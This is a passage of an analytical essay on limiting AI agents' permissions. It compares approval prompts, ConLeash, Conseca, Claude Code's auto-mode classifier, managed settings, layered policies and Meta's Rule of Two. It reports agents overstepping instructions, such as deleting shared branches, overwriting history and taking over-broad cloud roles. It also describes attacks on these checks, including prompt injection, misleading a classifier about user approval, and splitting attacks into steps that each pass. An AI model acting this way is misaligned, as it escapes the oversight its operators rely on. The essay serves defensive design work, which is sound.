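Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and ten of the requests are harmful. A user who refuses exactly those ten has the same 99% approval rate as a user who refuses ten at random and probably lets all the harmful ones through. The approval rate therefore can't distinguish a careful user from a careless one. Distinguishing them requires measuring how many of the harmful requests each user refuses.

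Other usage data do suggest that users approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because people may reject a safe plan if they want the work done differently. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had replaced the prompts with their own standing policy, often a very broad one.

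Anthropic also ran an experiment while preparing to replace most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did nothing, but the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply these results:

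| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped only six more than the classifier did alone.

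The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers before a prompt could reliably limit what an agent can do.

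### Offering the user narrower choices

Part of the problem is that ordinary prompts offer poor choices. "Allow once" leads to another prompt a minute later, and "always allow" gives away too much. Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers choices in between. It sits between the agent software and the MCP servers and describes each tool call by four properties:

```
boundary = (input location, output location, sensitivity, effects)
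```

The locations are where the data come from and where they go. Sensitivity records whether the call handles data from a place the user has marked as sensitive, or data derived from such a place. Effects include reading, writing, deleting and running code. A call goes ahead without a prompt if an earlier approval covers all four properties:

```
new call ⊑ approval   if and only if

    input location (new)    ⊑  input location (approved)
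    output location (new)   ⊑  output location (approved)
    sensitivity (new)       ⊆  sensitivity (approved)
    effects (new)           ⊆  effects (approved)
```

For locations, ⊑ means the first location lies within the second, as a file does within its folder. For sensitivity and effects, ⊆ means the approval includes everything the new call involves. An approval to read and write therefore covers a call that only reads, but not one that deletes.

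In Li and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. When the agent tries to search for prices, ConLeash lets the user allow searches of either the current file or the folder `/project/sales/`. The user picks the folder, so later searches there need no prompt. When the agent tries to search `/home/`, ConLeash prompts the user again. Suppose the user approves this too, and the agent compresses a sensitive file it finds there and tries to email the archive. ConLeash still treats the archive as sensitive and blocks the email, because the user wrote at the start, in ordinary English, that files from outside the project must never go to external recipients. Later approvals can't override such a ban.

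A language model translates each call and each written ban into these properties. A logic program then decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask. The program always gives the same answer for the same properties, but the model may get the properties wrong. Li and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for the translated version of a call, not for what the call does.

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model generated from descriptions of real tools and the researchers then checked. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. It allowed 98.3% of the calls that earlier approvals covered and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded them. The researchers determined the right answers by simulating ConLeash's own consent procedure, so the test shows mainly that the system follows its own rules. It did worse on users' bans, getting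 every step right in 86.4% of the ban-testing sequences that used one server and 73.9% of those that used several. ConLeash's policy language couldn't express some bans. For example, "Never add external attendees to calendar events" requires distinguishing internal from external email domains, which the language can't do.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. This difference is weak evidence about safety, because going beyond an approval includes harmless acts, such as writing to a second project folder, and auto mode tries to stop dangerous actions regardless of what the user approved earlier. If ConLeash prompted users at every detection, they would have to answer about one prompt for every five tool calls,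 and they might tire of these prompts as well.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. Beforehand, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, which limited the scope of each one, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash. People will evidently accept narrower permissions when the software suggests them, but these results don't show whether they would also refuse more dangerous requests.

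Delay is another obstacle. Li and colleagues report in their summary that ConLeash's logic program takes 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the model must first translate the call, which takes 4.69 seconds. An agent that made 100 calls would wait almost eight minutes. The researchers propose doing much of the translation in advance and storing the results.

### Writing a policy from the request

A model could instead write the whole policy as soon as the user states the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian, whose fixed policies either let an agent forward emails it shouldn't or stopped it from finishing any task, built a system called Conseca to do this. It works as follows:

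1. The developer decides which information an attacker is unlikely to control. In the prototype, this includes user names, email addresses, the date and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of any file or email.
2. The user types a request. A language model receives it together with the trusted information, the tools' documentation and some example policies.
3. For each operation, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what pattern its arguments must match and why. The developer can have the user approve the result.
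4. The agent starts work. It can read emails and files in full, but ordinary code compares each action it proposes with the policy before running it.
5. If the code refuses an action, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else. After ten failures in a row, it gives up.

The agent and the policy-writing model receive different inputs. An email containing hidden instructions may mislead the agent, but it cannot change the policy, because the policy-writing model never receives it.

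### One request through Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian give the policy that Conseca wrote when a user named Alice asked it to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". It forbids deleting emails. It allows sending one if the sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". Applied to some invented actions, those patterns would give these results:

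| Action the agent proposes | Decision | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to bob@work.com, subject "urgent: server down" | Allow | Yes |
| Send Alice's notes to a stranger at example.net | Refuse | Yes |
| Reply to bob@work.com, subject "Server down" | Refuse | No |
| Send Alice's private notes to carol@work.com, subject "urgent notes" | Allow | No |
| Send the same notes to carol@work.com.example.net | Allow | No |

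The third action fails because the model turned Alice's request for replies to urgent emails into a requirement about the subject line, which she never stated. The harm is small, since the agent receives the reason and can try again with the missing word. The fourth succeeds because the policy limits who receives an email but not what it contains, so a malicious colleague could still get an agent to send private notes. The fifth succeeds because the pattern matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so anyone who controls the unrelated domain example.net could receive the notes. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are awkward and suggest simpler conditions, such as checking how an argument ends.

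With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 test tasks, about as many as under the permissive fixed policy and two fewer than with no policy, a modest loss. Some of the loss came from blocking harmless steps, such as creating an empty summary file before writing in it, and the fixed policy caused similar failures. Conseca blocked the agent from forwarding the emails about security flaws in every task except the one in which the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that a policy can change with the request, but the security test used a single planted email, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general.

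### Other ways to derive a policy

Two related systems are Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), and MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025). Accounts of Progent differ about who writes its policies. Parkinson and colleagues describe a system that narrows an agent's policy automatically and widens it only with approval, while Li and colleagues describe policies that people write by hand, with triggers for updating them. Both could be right if a person writes the first policy and the software then adjusts it. The system may also have changed, since Parkinson and colleagues cite a May 2026 version of the Progent paper.

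Narrowing access is safer to automate than widening it because people soon notice a missing permission but may never notice an extra one, as with Android manifests.

According to Li and colleagues, MiniScope works out the hierarchy of an application's permissions and uses it to enforce least privilege automatically. It doesn't ask the user for consent or track where data go between steps. A model's choices can be narrower still, as in ceLLMate, where the model selects from policies that people have already written.

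### Letting a model approve each action

Auto mode lets the agent read files, edit files in the current project, and do anything the user has specifically allowed. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, to the classifier rather than writing a policy for the task.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where an attacker's text would usually appear. It also withholds the agent's explanations, because an agent might falsely write that the user had already approved a deletion, which could lead the classifier to allow it. When Anthropic tried including both the results and the explanations, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request.

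The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. The second look reduced wrong refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it let more harmful actions through. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

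In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

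Later results for auto mode are more favourable. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three of its models in an outside test of 72 prompt injection scenarios with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks off, so the test could show little about what the classifier added. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

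In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the request leaves out

People rarely say everything a policy-writer would need to know. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those in their own copy. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

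The missing details are often in places that an attacker can also write to. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Conseca's policy-writing model isn't allowed to read the email, which specifies the legitimate actions, so it can only guess what they are. If the developer let the model read the email, anyone who could send a convincing imitation could influence the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues left the same problem unsolved for the GitLab agent's second request.

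Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, which keeps out hostile text but also removes useful evidence. For example, the classifier can't tell whether an agent found a job's name in a list returned by a tool or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation for better resistance to prompt injection.

A system can reduce the conflict by passing on only a small piece of untrusted material, such as an amount of money, after checking that it is a number. It can also ask the user for the one detail it lacks. This reintroduces user prompts, but a question about which job to cancel is easier to answer well than the fiftieth request to run a shell command.

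Even information that a developer trusts can be unsafe. The Conseca prototype trusts file names, but an attacker can name an attachment that the user later saves. Tsai and Bagdasarian see a similar risk in email addresses, which can be long enough to hold instructions. They suggest that a developer might trust only addresses from a monitored domain.

Rules that are correct for each action can still permit a harmful series of actions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca because an agent under an attacker's influence could predict what the policy allows and divide an attack into steps that each pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that Conseca checks actions one at a time, and give the example of an agent that floods inboxes with emails that would each be harmless alone. Rules about sequences are harder to write because a sequence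 can contain any number of actions. ConLeash handles one important kind of sequence rule by tracking sensitive data from step to step.

### Can the agent choose the least powerful tool itself?

Generated policies matter more because agents don't reliably choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested 11 models on 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools, three more powerful ones, and a limit of five turns. Six of the models had over-privileged runs in more than 30% of the scenarios. A run counted as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, even if those it had tried had failed with temporary errors.

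GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Some people would consider the choice reasonable after two tries, especially if the work was urgent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* also reports wide variation between models, from a rate of 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

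Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from choosing tools with more privilege than it needed. One such method reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model may learn to recognise malicious requests without learning to prefer limited tools for innocent ones. Training aimed at privilege worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

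The study tested how models choose tools, not how they write policies, and a model may be better at one than the other. But an agent's own choice can't replace an outside limit. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff's use of Claude. Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the cloud account, which the classifier blocked.

### Who is the author when a model writes the policy?

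The model writes the rules, but people decide what it has to work with. The three systems with published details divide the work differently:

| System | What people supply | What a model supplies | What decides on each action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConLeash | Approvals and bans | A description of each call and a translation of each ban | A logic program, or the user |
| Conseca | The request, the trusted information and example policies | The rules for the task | Ordinary code |
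| Auto mode | The request, general rules about what to block and a list of trusted services | A judgement of whether the action is safe and authorised | Fixed rules for simple cases, otherwise the model |

A policy-writing model cannot grant access on its own authority. It can only select from the permissions the operator has given the agent's account, and Surapani and colleagues point out that a particular user may not be entitled to all of them. A user who reviews and accepts a generated policy grants the permissions in it. If nobody reviews the policy, whoever configured the system to apply such policies automatically has in effect approved it in advance.

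Reviewing a generated policy takes more than reading its explanation. According to Conseca's explanation of Alice's policy, the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list, but the policy's pattern accepts addresses that are not on any list. A user who read only the explanation would approve a stricter policy than the one Conseca enforced. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps on software, to check that the explanation matches the policy.

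Before any request arrives, people must also set the maximum access the agent can ever have, like the outer envelope in elastic least privilege, to limit the damage a mistaken policy can do. They must also decide in advance which information the policy-writer may trust. A model can't safely decide this from the same information, because an attacker could write that their text is trustworthy.

Some rules should hold whatever the user asks. Auto mode's more than twenty default rules cover actions such as changing the agent's own permissions and switching off logs. Its newer version also blocks the agent from sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also has to be told which services belong to the organisation. Anthropic's default settings trust only the code repository in which the agent is working,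 and the user or the operator has to list the rest.

Finally, somebody has to decide what happens when the policy doesn't settle whether to allow a request. Auto mode passes control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. Ending the session is a sensible default for coding, because the work can wait, but an operator whose agent keeps a service running overnight might need a different default.

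## What belongs in a system-wide policy, and how do the layers combine?

When auto mode stops an agent from sending company code to an outsider, the user can exit auto mode and send it anyway. That is reasonable if the code belongs to the user. A company that never wants its code sent outside needs a rule that its staff and their agents cannot switch off. Operating systems have had such rules for decades, and cloud platforms and some coding agents now have versions of them.

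### Rules that a file's owner cannot loosen

Most access control on a personal computer is discretionary, meaning that a file's owner decides who else can use it. On Linux, Alice can make her notes private or public with a single command. Any program she starts runs with her rights, so a coding agent under her account could also make the notes public, and the operating system would treat the change as hers.

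Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that owners and their programs cannot change. The best-known example is SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000 and which joined the main Linux kernel in 2003. SELinux gives every process and every file a label, and its policy lists what a process with one label may do to a file with another. A simplified rule for a web server looks like this:

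```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { open read };
```

The rule lets the web server, whose processes have the label `httpd_t`, open and read the website's pages, which have the other label. When the server tries to open a file, Linux first checks the ordinary permissions that the file's owner set. If those allow it, SELinux looks for a matching rule and denies access if it finds none.

Suppose Alice makes her notes readable by everyone, and an attacker then takes over the web server. The ordinary permission check passes, but SELinux blocks the attacker from reading the notes because they have the label for home directories, which the standard policy doesn't let the web server read. SELinux blocks this even if the server runs with administrator rights, because it checks those processes too.

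This protection takes a lot of work to maintain. A policy for a whole system contains tens of thousands of rules, and somebody has to label every file correctly. An administrator who moves a website to a new directory may find that the server can no longer read it because the files have the wrong label, even though their ordinary permissions are right. The proper fix is to relabel the files. A quicker fix is to use a tool that turns logged refusals into new permissions, but if the log includes refused attacks, the tool will permit those too. The quickest is to turn SELinux off, which installation guides for other software have often recommended.

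Linux distributors reduced the trouble by applying their policies to fewer programs. Red Hat's standard policy mainly confines system services. Most programs that users start themselves run unconfined, and that would normally include a coding agent that Alice starts from her command line.

### Limits on a whole organisation's cloud accounts

A company that uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) may have hundreds of separate accounts, each with its own administrator. It can group them in a tree and attach service control policies to the whole tree, a branch or a single account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies set the maximum permissions anyone in an account can have, but the account's administrator must still grant them. An account gets only what every level above it permits. If the company forbids deleting backups, an agent can't delete one even if the account's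 administrator gives it full administrator rights.

The limits don't apply to the management account, from which the company runs the whole tree, so they don't restrict an agent working there. They also don't apply to outsiders whom a storage bucket's own policy lets in, or to certain roles that AWS's own services use.

A company can write its limits as a list of what it allows or a list of what it forbids. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* describes a list of what is forbidden as the default, and says it takes less maintenance because nobody has to update the list when AWS adds a service. But every new service then starts out permitted, which is the opposite of the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

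AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* puts broad limits on the role an agent runs under, limits for one operation on a temporary credential, and limits that depend on the user on the user's token. Service control policies cover actions that are "never appropriate regardless of task-level permissions". AWS also recommends setting a fixed maximum on the permissions of each agent's role, because an agent that can edit access policies could otherwise give itself more privileges.

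### Managed settings in coding agents

Coding agents often run on laptops, where a cloud policy cannot control which files they read, so the agents' makers let organisations send settings to every machine.

In Claude Code, an organisation's settings override those of the user and the project, as Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains. For a few settings, a stricter value from a lower layer still applies. For example, a user can lower the organisation's cap on how much effort the model puts into a task, but cannot raise it.

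Users of Claude Code can normally add their own entries to the organisation's list of permitted actions, so deploying a list doesn't restrict them to it. To restrict them, the company has to turn on a separate setting that makes Claude Code ignore permissions set by anyone else. Denials don't need this setting, because a matching denial at any level takes precedence, according to *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides.

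An organisation can also weaken its policy by accident if it sends two. By default, Claude Code applies the highest-ranking source and ignores most of the others. If a security team puts a strict policy file on each laptop and another team later sends a short policy from Anthropic's servers, the short policy replaces most of the strict one. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

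OpenAI's *Managed configuration* for its coding agent, Codex, distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change, though their changes last only until Codex next starts. A requirement can restrict which sandbox modes users may choose, which MCP servers they may enable and which files Codex may read. Requirements about shell commands can forbid a command or make Codex ask first, but they can't permit one. They combine with the user's own rules, and the most restrictive decision applies.

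Where a rule takes effect matters as much as who wrote it. According to the UT Austin slides, a ban on commands starting with `rm -rf`, which deletes files, doesn't stop the agent from running a script that deletes the same files. An operating-system sandbox can stop both, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can also edit the managed file, so companies use software that regularly restores the original.

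Mistral, a French AI company, has an equivalent feature. Its *Admin config* calls the feature "a distribution mechanism, not a security control", because users who control their own machine can bypass it. A workspace's administrator can also turn off the organisation's configuration for that workspace. By the definition used here, the feature isn't a system-wide policy, though it may still be a convenient way to give people safe defaults.

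### Instruction hierarchies do not block calls

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution also rank authorities, but they are not access policies. Both put the company's rules first, then the instructions of whoever built the application, then the user's. If an application's prompt limits refunds to $100 and a customer claims by email that the limit is now $1,000, a model that follows the hierarchy ignores the claim. But if the model mistakenly requests the larger refund, the hierarchy doesn't stop the refund tool from paying it.

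Something outside the model has to block such a call. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all of them checked file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text. By contrast, an operating system puts its checks in the kernel, where an ordinary program can't alter them.

Hierarchies also resolve disagreements differently from separate access controls. Anthropic's constitution lets operators widen some of Claude's default behaviour as well as narrow it, so a higher authority can permit something that would otherwise be disallowed. When separate access controls must all allow an action, one party's refusal blocks it whatever the others permit. A hierarchy is still useful within those limits because it helps the model choose among the actions the controls allow.

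### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do only what every layer allows:

```
effective access = what the tool declares
                 ∩ what the operator grants
                 ∩ what the task needs
                 ∩ what the system-wide policy allows
```

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all four sets, so a single denial blocks it. This rule extends Android's requirement that user, developer and platform all consent, and Red Hat's overlap between a user's rights and an agent's. The third set is always an estimate, which may come from the user's approvals or from a model-generated policy.

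Working out one of these sets may require combining several grants. According to AWS, a role can read a storage bucket in the same account if either the role's policy or the bucket's own policy allows it. An operator who checks only the agent's role could therefore underestimate what the agent can reach. An explicit denial in either policy overrides the permission.

Consider an invented example. A shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and an employee gives it a message from Dana, whose $40 kettle arrived broken. She wants a refund and an email confirming it. The layers are as follows:

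- The tools can read any order, refund an order up to the price paid, and send email to any address.
- The operator's grant covers all orders, refunds up to $100 and email to any address.
- The task needs Dana's order, a $40 refund and an email to the address on the order.
- The system-wide policy forbids refunds above $500 and email attachments to anyone outside the company.

| Action | Tool | Operator | Task | System-wide | Result |
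| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read Dana's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund Dana $40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email Dana a confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund another customer $90 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Email a marketing firm a spreadsheet of customers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Delete Dana's order | No | No | No | Yes | Refused |

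### When a layer is missing or too broad

If nothing limits the agent to the current task, it can use everything the operator has granted it when handling any complaint. A sentence planted in one customer's message could make it refund 50 other orders at $100 each. The shop would lose $5,000 without the agent breaking the operator's limit or the system-wide one, because both apply to single refunds. A system-wide cap of $1,000 a day on the agent's refunds would limit the loss without anyone having to know in advance which refunds were legitimate.

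An operator's grant that is too broad does no harm until the task layer makes a mistake. Suppose the agent uses a manager's account with no refund limit. A customer who paid $450 for a coffee machine asks for $45 back because a part is missing, and the model that writes the task's policy misreads the amount as $450. The tool accepts the refund because the customer did pay that much, and the system-wide policy allows it because its limit is $500. Only the operator's $100 limit, which the manager's account doesn't have, would have stopped it.

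The system-wide policy matters most when the user is mistaken. An employee fooled by an impostor's email might ask the agent to send the customer spreadsheet to a marketing firm. The task requires sending the file, the operator allows email to any address, and the tool can send attachments, so only the system-wide ban on attachments blocks the email.

If the email tool has no manifest declaring what it may access, the other three layers won't detect the tool's own code secretly copying every message to another server, because they check only the calls that the agent makes to the tool. A sandbox that enforced a manifest would block the connection, as AgentBound did with the tampered Google Maps server.

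When software can't read a layer, it can treat the missing policy as allowing nothing, which stops work, or as allowing everything, which leaves the agent limited only by the other layers. AWS treats a missing policy as allowing nothing, so if a company removes the standard policy that permits all services and doesn't replace it, every action in its member accounts fails. Mistral's tool treats it as allowing everything and falls back on the user's own settings.

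How Claude Code handles a policy it can't read depends on what went wrong. It refuses to start if the managed file is damaged, and if it can't read a list of denials, it also withholds the permissions that accompany the list. But if the operating system won't let it open the file, and no other source supplies a policy, it starts without one. Codex's behaviour is less certain. According to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, Codex continues without its cloud-managed requirements if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy, but some versions of its published code refuse to load in that case. A company that depends on those requirements should disconnect a test machine to check how its version behaves.

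More layers also mean more wrongful refusals. If each of the four layers wrongly refused 2% of legitimate actions, and their mistakes were independent, together they would refuse almost 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). This is a reason to limit each layer to what its author knows well.

### Why some limits must cover combinations

The rule so far applies to one action at a time. Suppose the employee asks the shop's agent to clear all of the day's complaints in one session. The agent now needs to read every complaining customer's order and email each of them. One complaint contains a hidden instruction to include the other customers' home addresses in the reply. The agent is allowed to read those orders and to email that customer, and it needs no attachment because it can type the addresses into the message. If it follows the instruction, the rule allows every action, even though together they disclose private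 data to a stranger.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this problem, using the example of an assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Under the rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
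- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a task that needs all three properties should run under supervision, for example with a person approving actions.

The rule suits a system-wide policy because somebody can apply it without knowing the task, but it is crude. A diagram on Conffab's page labels every pair of properties "safe", yet an agent that reads strangers' text and can send email could send abuse to thousands of people, even if it holds no private data. Many useful agents also need all three properties. The shop's agent needs them even to handle only Dana's complaint, since it reads her message, looks up her order and pays her. The shop could have a person approve each reply, or let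 the agent send only a fixed confirmation with the order number and amount filled in, which could leak almost nothing.

A limit on combinations also has to count access that the agent has already given up, as the leasing scheme of Parkinson and colleagues does. In that scheme, a session keeps each property until somebody discards the session's context, and any sub-agents inherit the session's properties. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated program.

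Unrelated agents can therefore assemble a forbidden combination between them. One of the shop's agents might read complaints and write notes on each order, while another reads the notes and emails customers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such pairs before deployment. It draws a link from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something that the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. The permissions involved must also be sensitive enough, or far enough apart in the organisation's structure, to pass a threshold that the organisation sets. Reviewers then consider each agent together with all the agents it can reach through those links. The method also covers an agent that has no access to a secret but can approve another agent's request for it. A link shows only that influence is possible,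 so the method is likely to flag many harmless pairs.

### Elastic least privilege

An agent gets no warning of a ban on combinations until it reaches the ban. Parkinson and colleagues' leasing scheme, elastic least privilege, makes access harder to obtain as the agent approaches the ban. The agent's owner chooses its baseline and envelope, and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling, which applies inside every owner's envelope.

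The price per minute is the total weight of the leased permissions (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering) times a multiplier, s. The multiplier depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

```
φ = properties of the forbidden combination that the session has
    ÷ properties in the combination

s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

For Meta's three properties, this gives:

| Properties in the session | φ | s |
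| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Infinite, so the system refuses |

If the organisation forbids several combinations, the price depends on the one the session is closest to completing. The system checks the ceiling before it calculates any price, so a session can't gain the last property of a forbidden combination even if the owner grants extra credit.

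In the shop, the scheme would treat the same refund differently depending on what the agent had read. Dana's message is untrusted text, so the session starts with one property. If the agent otherwise reads only the public product catalogue, it can still lease permission to issue a refund, which adds a second property because a refund changes something outside the session. If the agent reads Dana's private order instead, the order adds the second property, and the system won't lease the refund permission at any price because the refund would add a third. The shop would have to approve the refund as an exception, or pass the order number and amount through a trusted check to a separate session that had read neither the message nor the order.

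The multiplier applies to everything the agent has leased, so adding a permission can raise the price of those it already holds. An agent therefore gains nothing by acquiring a dangerous set of permissions through many small requests.

The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold, even if an attacker controls the model. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 600 + (60 × 5) = 900 units in an hour. Read access to a private repository uses at least 3 units a minute, or 180 an hour, in a session that has also read untrusted text. The agent could keep at most five such repositories open for the whole hour, though it could copy them in far less time.

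Elastic least privilege is still an untested proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that any metered budget would give the same kind of limit. The changing prices are meant to steer the agent towards cheaper permissions, but it isn't known whether agents would respond to them. Simple labels showing each tool's privilege mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, which is only mildly encouraging. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices but have no budget, and agents with both prices and an enforced budget.

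Even the ceiling depends on demanding assumptions. Every credential the agent can use has to pass through the system that sets the prices, including any its tools have kept. Somebody also has to label each resource correctly, because the ceiling will permit a forbidden combination if a tool is wrongly labeled as having no outside channel. An attacker could exhaust the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which resources are sensitive.

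### Do central rules ignore local needs?

The people who write system-wide rules rarely see the work that the rules affect. Anthropic documents a small example with Cowork, an assistant in its desktop application. Cowork runs on Claude Code and gets access to the user's chosen folder through permissions it supplies at the start of a session. If an administrator turns on the lock that ignores everyone else's permissions, Claude Code discards Cowork's too. In a session that should ask before each edit, Cowork can't show the prompt, so Claude reports that the write is blocked. The administrator can restore access by listing the folders centrally, but has to find out which folders people use.

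Local users may also have good reasons to accept a risk. The UT Austin slides include the instructor's Claude Code settings, which let the agent run any shell command without asking, except those matching about 20 patterns for well-known disastrous commands. The instructor warns students not to copy these settings, and says that everything important is already saved elsewhere and that the instructor reviews the agent's changes. A central ban on such settings would constantly interrupt the instructor and protect little. But a colleague with no backups could have identical settings, and an administrator looking only at the two settings files couldn't tell which person had backups.

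Rules that obstruct work also encourage people to avoid them, as the history of SELinux shows. A coding agent's settings are even easier to avoid. Anthropic points out that managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by using the same model through another tool. A strict policy might therefore leave the organisation with less control than a moderate one.

Central rules should allow some variation across an organization. OpenAI reports that its own staff use Codex under enforced requirements, and that it tests different configurations by team, user group or environment. Codex can also apply a looser sandbox rule to dedicated development machines than to laptops. AWS urges companies to try a new limit on a few accounts before applying it to all of them, and to check the logs for services each account uses, so that the limit doesn't lock people out. But each variation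 could loosen a rule that should apply everywhere, so only central administrators must be able to create one.

It also helps to enforce a rule at the resource instead of in the agent software. If the company's code host blocks the publishing of private repositories, switching agents doesn't get around the block. The same is true of a cloud policy that protects backups, and of a firewall outside the laptop as long as the laptop's traffic passes through it.

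The objection is strongest against rules about how people do their own work, where the person who takes the risk also bears most of the loss. It is much weaker against rules that protect customers' data or other teams' systems, because the person who wants an exception would not be the one harmed. An administrator can write these protective rules without understanding each task: agents may not delete backups, switch off logs, change their own permissions, exceed a daily refund limit, or combine Meta's three properties without supervision. But an administrator who doesn't understand the task can't decide which order the agent should read or whether Dana should get $40. When a general rule blocks legitimate work, a named person can approve that one use without changing the rule.

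## Who is responsible under law and official guidance?

A company can decide which of its staff write each layer of an access policy. The law may also assign part of that work to a particular party, or make one party pay when a permission turns out to be too broad.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The provider is therefore usually a developer, and the deployer is an operator. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and several others.)

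### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so both the vendor and the employer have detailed duties.

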